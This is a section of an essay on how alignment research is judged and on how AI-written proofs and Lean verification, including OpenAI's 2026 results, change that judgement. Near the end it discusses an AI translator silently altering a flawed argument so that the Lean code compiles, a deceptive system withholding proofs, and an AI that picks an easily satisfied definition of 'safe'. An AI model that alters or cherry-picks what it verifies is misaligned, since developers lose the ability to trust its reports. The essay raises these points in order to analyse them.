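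A funder like this judges proposals, so it doesn't have to decide in advance what a finished result looks like. But it does have to compare applicants, and one who can name a conjecture and a method has an advantage over one who says the question itself needs work.

People have also proposed a peer-reviewed journal for alignment. Its editors would have to answer the question that the 2016 reviewers faced. They could ask that a conceptual paper describe the earlier confusion, quote somebody competent who had been caught in it, and show what people can now do that they couldn't before. For a failure story, they could ask a referee to try to refute it, and print the attempt. Both practices would give outsiders a record they could assess, which a list of accepted papers doesn't.

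### Evidence about careers

Careers are harder to document than papers and grants. Leike won an award for a paper in 2016 and later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. But that paper was about learning in general, and one successful career can't show whether proving theorems helped him more than other work would have.

Most of the remaining evidence is personal testimony. In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), Turner, who was then planning a dissertation on limiting the impact of AI systems, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had in private, though he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. He later published the power-seeking theorems, so he didn't lack publishable results. Only people with access to MIRI's unpublished work could say whether he repeated any of it.

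Another commenter in Bensinger's thread was concerned about people who might join the field in five years, because they learn from published research and use it to judge whether they are suited to the work. The commenter suggested that MIRI could at least post rough notes once it was confident that a topic was safe. David Manheim, who saw the same issue in biosecurity, agreed that separating what they think about from what they can discuss is a real burden on researchers, though none of the commenters had figures.

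No public data show how many mathematicians turned down alignment work because it lacked respectable publications, or whether people who left academia for MIRI or ARC found it hard to return. Nobody has compared the later careers of people who proved theorems with those of people who wrote failure stories or worked on concepts. A researcher could find out some of this fairly easily. ARC has the names of its prize winners, and the researcher could check where those winners, the people who wrote MIRI's early papers and the ILIAD speakers were working five years later, then ask them which of their results had helped them get there.

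## What changes when AI systems can write proofs

Journals and hiring committees could judge mathematicians by their theorems partly because theorems were hard to prove, but in 2026 AI systems began proving them in large numbers.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with a smooth flow reaching infinite speed at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and the Lean version took another 17.

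In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) thought people had overlooked the Lean version of OpenAI's proof. Cook quotes a 2005 estimate that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a week. At that rate, one person would have needed nearly two years to formalize the first 96 pages of OpenAI's paper, and probably longer because research papers are denser than textbooks.

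### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, in fields from number theory to theoretical computer science. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

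OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error a day after releasing 722, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Mint, OpenAI also revised 14 more to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

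Accounts differ on who found the mistakes. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a report that the three withdrawals came after experts spotted a significant error.

These 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but they include only those in which somebody noticed a mistake early. A company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification. In late November, Infobae reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be right or repairable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

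Checking the rest by hand is slow because many of the papers are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the 1,147-page proof remains private. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

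### What a Lean proof certifies

A theorem in Lean starts with a formal statement, and the rest of the code builds a proof of it. If the code compiles without extra axioms or the keyword "sorry", which lets an author skip a step, then the statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided that Lean itself has no bugs. This is true whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

The certificate doesn't cover the connection between the code and the paper. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) divide that connection into two parts. The formal statement has to represent the theorem adequately, and the formal steps have to track the steps of the written proof.

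One example of bad representation is an early attempt to prove the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about primes, in the proof assistant Isabelle. The steps followed the written proof, but "prime" was mistakenly defined so that no number satisfied the definition. Any statement is true of every member of an empty set, so Isabelle accepted the proof.

People guard against this by testing definitions on cases where they know the answer, such as confirming that 7 counts as prime and 9 doesn't. DeDeo and Duede quote a leader of one large formalization project, who says some mistakes go unnoticed until someone tries "something very bizarre or very deep". A computer can check the proof with near certainty, but people gain confidence in the definitions gradually, from examples, as in science.

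A formal proof can contain a lot to check. The written proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a recent result, has 17 labelled statements, while its Lean version has at least 910 declarations, each a definition or a small theorem. Readers who only want to trust the final theorem can skip the lemmas, which the computer has checked, but they still have to read every definition that the final statement depends on.

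DeDeo and Duede illustrate tracking with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose *N* is the largest. The product of all the numbers up to *N*, plus 1, is not divisible by any number from 2 to *N*, so it must be a larger prime, which is a contradiction. The mistake is concluding that this number must itself be prime. If *N* is 5, the number is 121, which is 11 × 11. The correct proof says only that some prime larger than *N* divides it. Lean users have proved the theorem, but their proofs don't show whether this argument works.

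### A Lean proof that differs from its paper

An AI translator can hide a mistake like that one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it equals −1 and the original equals 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the code compiled. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled would think Lean had verified the bad proof.

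Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of one function using the derivatives of another. It requires four more derivatives of the second function than it controls of the first. The closest Lean theorem requires five more, so it is weaker. A later bound involving pressure differs in both its formula and its argument.

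They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to the Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the paper still needs ordinary refereeing, even if the theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could translate all mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This is a worst-case result about all possible texts, so people can still translate a particular paper carefully, just as programmers can often show that a particular program stops.

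How much a mismatch matters depends on what people want the proof for. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. They do not consider merely generating correct proofs a contribution to mathematics. Jeremy Avigad, a leading defender of the Standard View, holds that a formal derivation is enough to justify the informal claim.

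Someone deciding whether to switch on an AI system mainly needs justification, so Avigad's standard fits that decision better. But they would also want to know what happens if one of the theorem's assumptions is slightly false, and would probably look at where the written proof uses it. If the computer checked a different argument, the written proof could mislead them.

### Theorems as a proxy for concepts

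In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis argues that mathematicians created value by introducing concepts but earned their living by proving theorems. This worked because solving a big conjecture usually required a new concept, so a proof was good evidence that its author had found one.

Bessis, who left academia to start a machine learning company, offers his own career as an example. He thinks his best work was a pair of definitions in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. He later used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation.

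When AI systems write proofs, a new theorem is less likely to come with new concepts. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released ten research questions under the name First Proof. Daniel Litt, whom Bessis quotes, estimated that AI systems had solved six to eight of them across all attempts combined. He noticed that human mathematicians often develop useful new objects and terms as they solve a problem, while the models "usually just plow ahead".

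Litt also complained that the models produced a lot of nonsense and that only one solution had a credible formal version. The complaint about formal versions quickly became outdated, since OpenAI now supplies hundreds of Lean proofs, but the complaint about unreadable papers still applies.

Bessis also describes a theorem that he announced on the last slide of a talk and never wrote up. He had hoped a younger mathematician would finish it, but he now thinks his claim removed the incentive. Jaffe and Quinn described such dead areas in 1993, and an unreadable AI proof could create one in the same way. Inc. Russia reports that three complexity theorists who agreed in October to check another OpenAI result have asked how the field should credit people who verify and explain such work.

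Disputes over credit have already begun. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that even a rumour about someone's project can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve the problem first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions.

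It is also getting harder to judge researchers by the theorems they publish. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution.

Some mathematicians see more than brute force in the new proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls OpenAI's solutions to two problems "deeply creative". He says both use a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory (the study of long-run behaviour in dynamical systems), even though the problems "could not be farther apart".

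This was a first reaction, posted within days of the release. It also doesn't quite answer Bessis, because the model reused a human concept rather than inventing one. But most human theorems reuse other people's concepts too, and mathematicians count it as insight when someone sees that an old idea applies in an unexpected place.

Bessis himself quotes Peter Scholze, who says that people can't find the right definitions by pure thought and have to find problems that require them. If that is right, AI solutions could help, since Sauer now has a reason to ask what his two problems have in common. They could also do harm if people stop struggling with the problems that would have led them to a new definition.

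### Handing alignment theory to AI systems

Alignment researchers have an extra reason to want work they can check from AI systems, because they may not be able to trust the system that produces it. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research lists formal methods as one way to evaluate such work. A deceptive system could withhold a proof, but it would struggle to get Lean to accept an invalid one. Researchers have no comparable way to check a failure story or a new concept.

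In the discussion of Kosoy's 2023 agenda, one reader complained that people like to talk about automating alignment research but few think hard about what large numbers of automated researchers should do, and suggested they might work on Kosoy's problems. Another reader found her agenda attractive but thought safety results about an idealized superintelligent agent were overrated compared with agendas that rely on automated research.

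A faithful attempt to formalize the debate theorem's flawed first version in Lean would probably have exposed the error, because the faulty step wouldn't have compiled. But an AI translator might have silently changed the definition of stability until the proof worked, much as GPT-6 Astra changed the factors in the cubic. The mistaken paper would then have come with a valid Lean theorem, and only someone who compared the paper's definition with the Lean one would have noticed.

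The danger is greater if the AI system also chooses the definitions. Suppose developers ask for a proof that some system is safe, and the AI tries 1,000 definitions of "safe" and reports one for which it found a proof. Every step may be valid, but the AI is more likely to find a proof for a definition that is easy to satisfy. At worst, nothing counts as unsafe, just as nothing counted as prime in the Isabelle proof. Developers would need to see the definitions for which the AI failed to find a proof, as well as the one it reported.

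Being able to get proofs with little effort could also help people choose better definitions. A theorist could propose a definition of "agent" and ask an AI system to prove something absurd from it, for instance that a rock is an agent. They could check automatically whether a power-seeking theorem still holds after a change like Thorstad's Dreamland, which only redescribes shutdown. For ARC's heuristic estimator, they could look for a proof that some of the desired properties contradict each other.

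That last search would cover only the properties that ARC has stated precisely. An AI system could suggest definitions for the two properties that are still informal, but people would have to judge whether those definitions capture what mathematicians do, because a proof checker can't.

### Theorems that depend on conjectures

AI provers also change how far people can rely on theorems that assume a conjecture. On 26 October, OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which you choose yes or no for each variable to meet a list of conditions. Under the hypothesis, any general method for solving these puzzles takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

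Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate it in 1999, are to check the disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version at their request.

If the disproof is right, theorems that assume the hypothesis are still valid but no longer give anyone a reason to believe their conclusions. A developer who switches on an AI system on the grounds that it is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true takes the same kind of risk, though perhaps a much smaller one.

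People can be more confident of a conjecture that AI systems have tried and failed to refute. Suppose they are 95 per cent sure of it, and an AI system would refute it half the time if it were false. A failed attempt then raises their confidence to about 97 per cent. OpenAI has thousands of failed attempts that could serve as this kind of evidence. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems its model couldn't solve.
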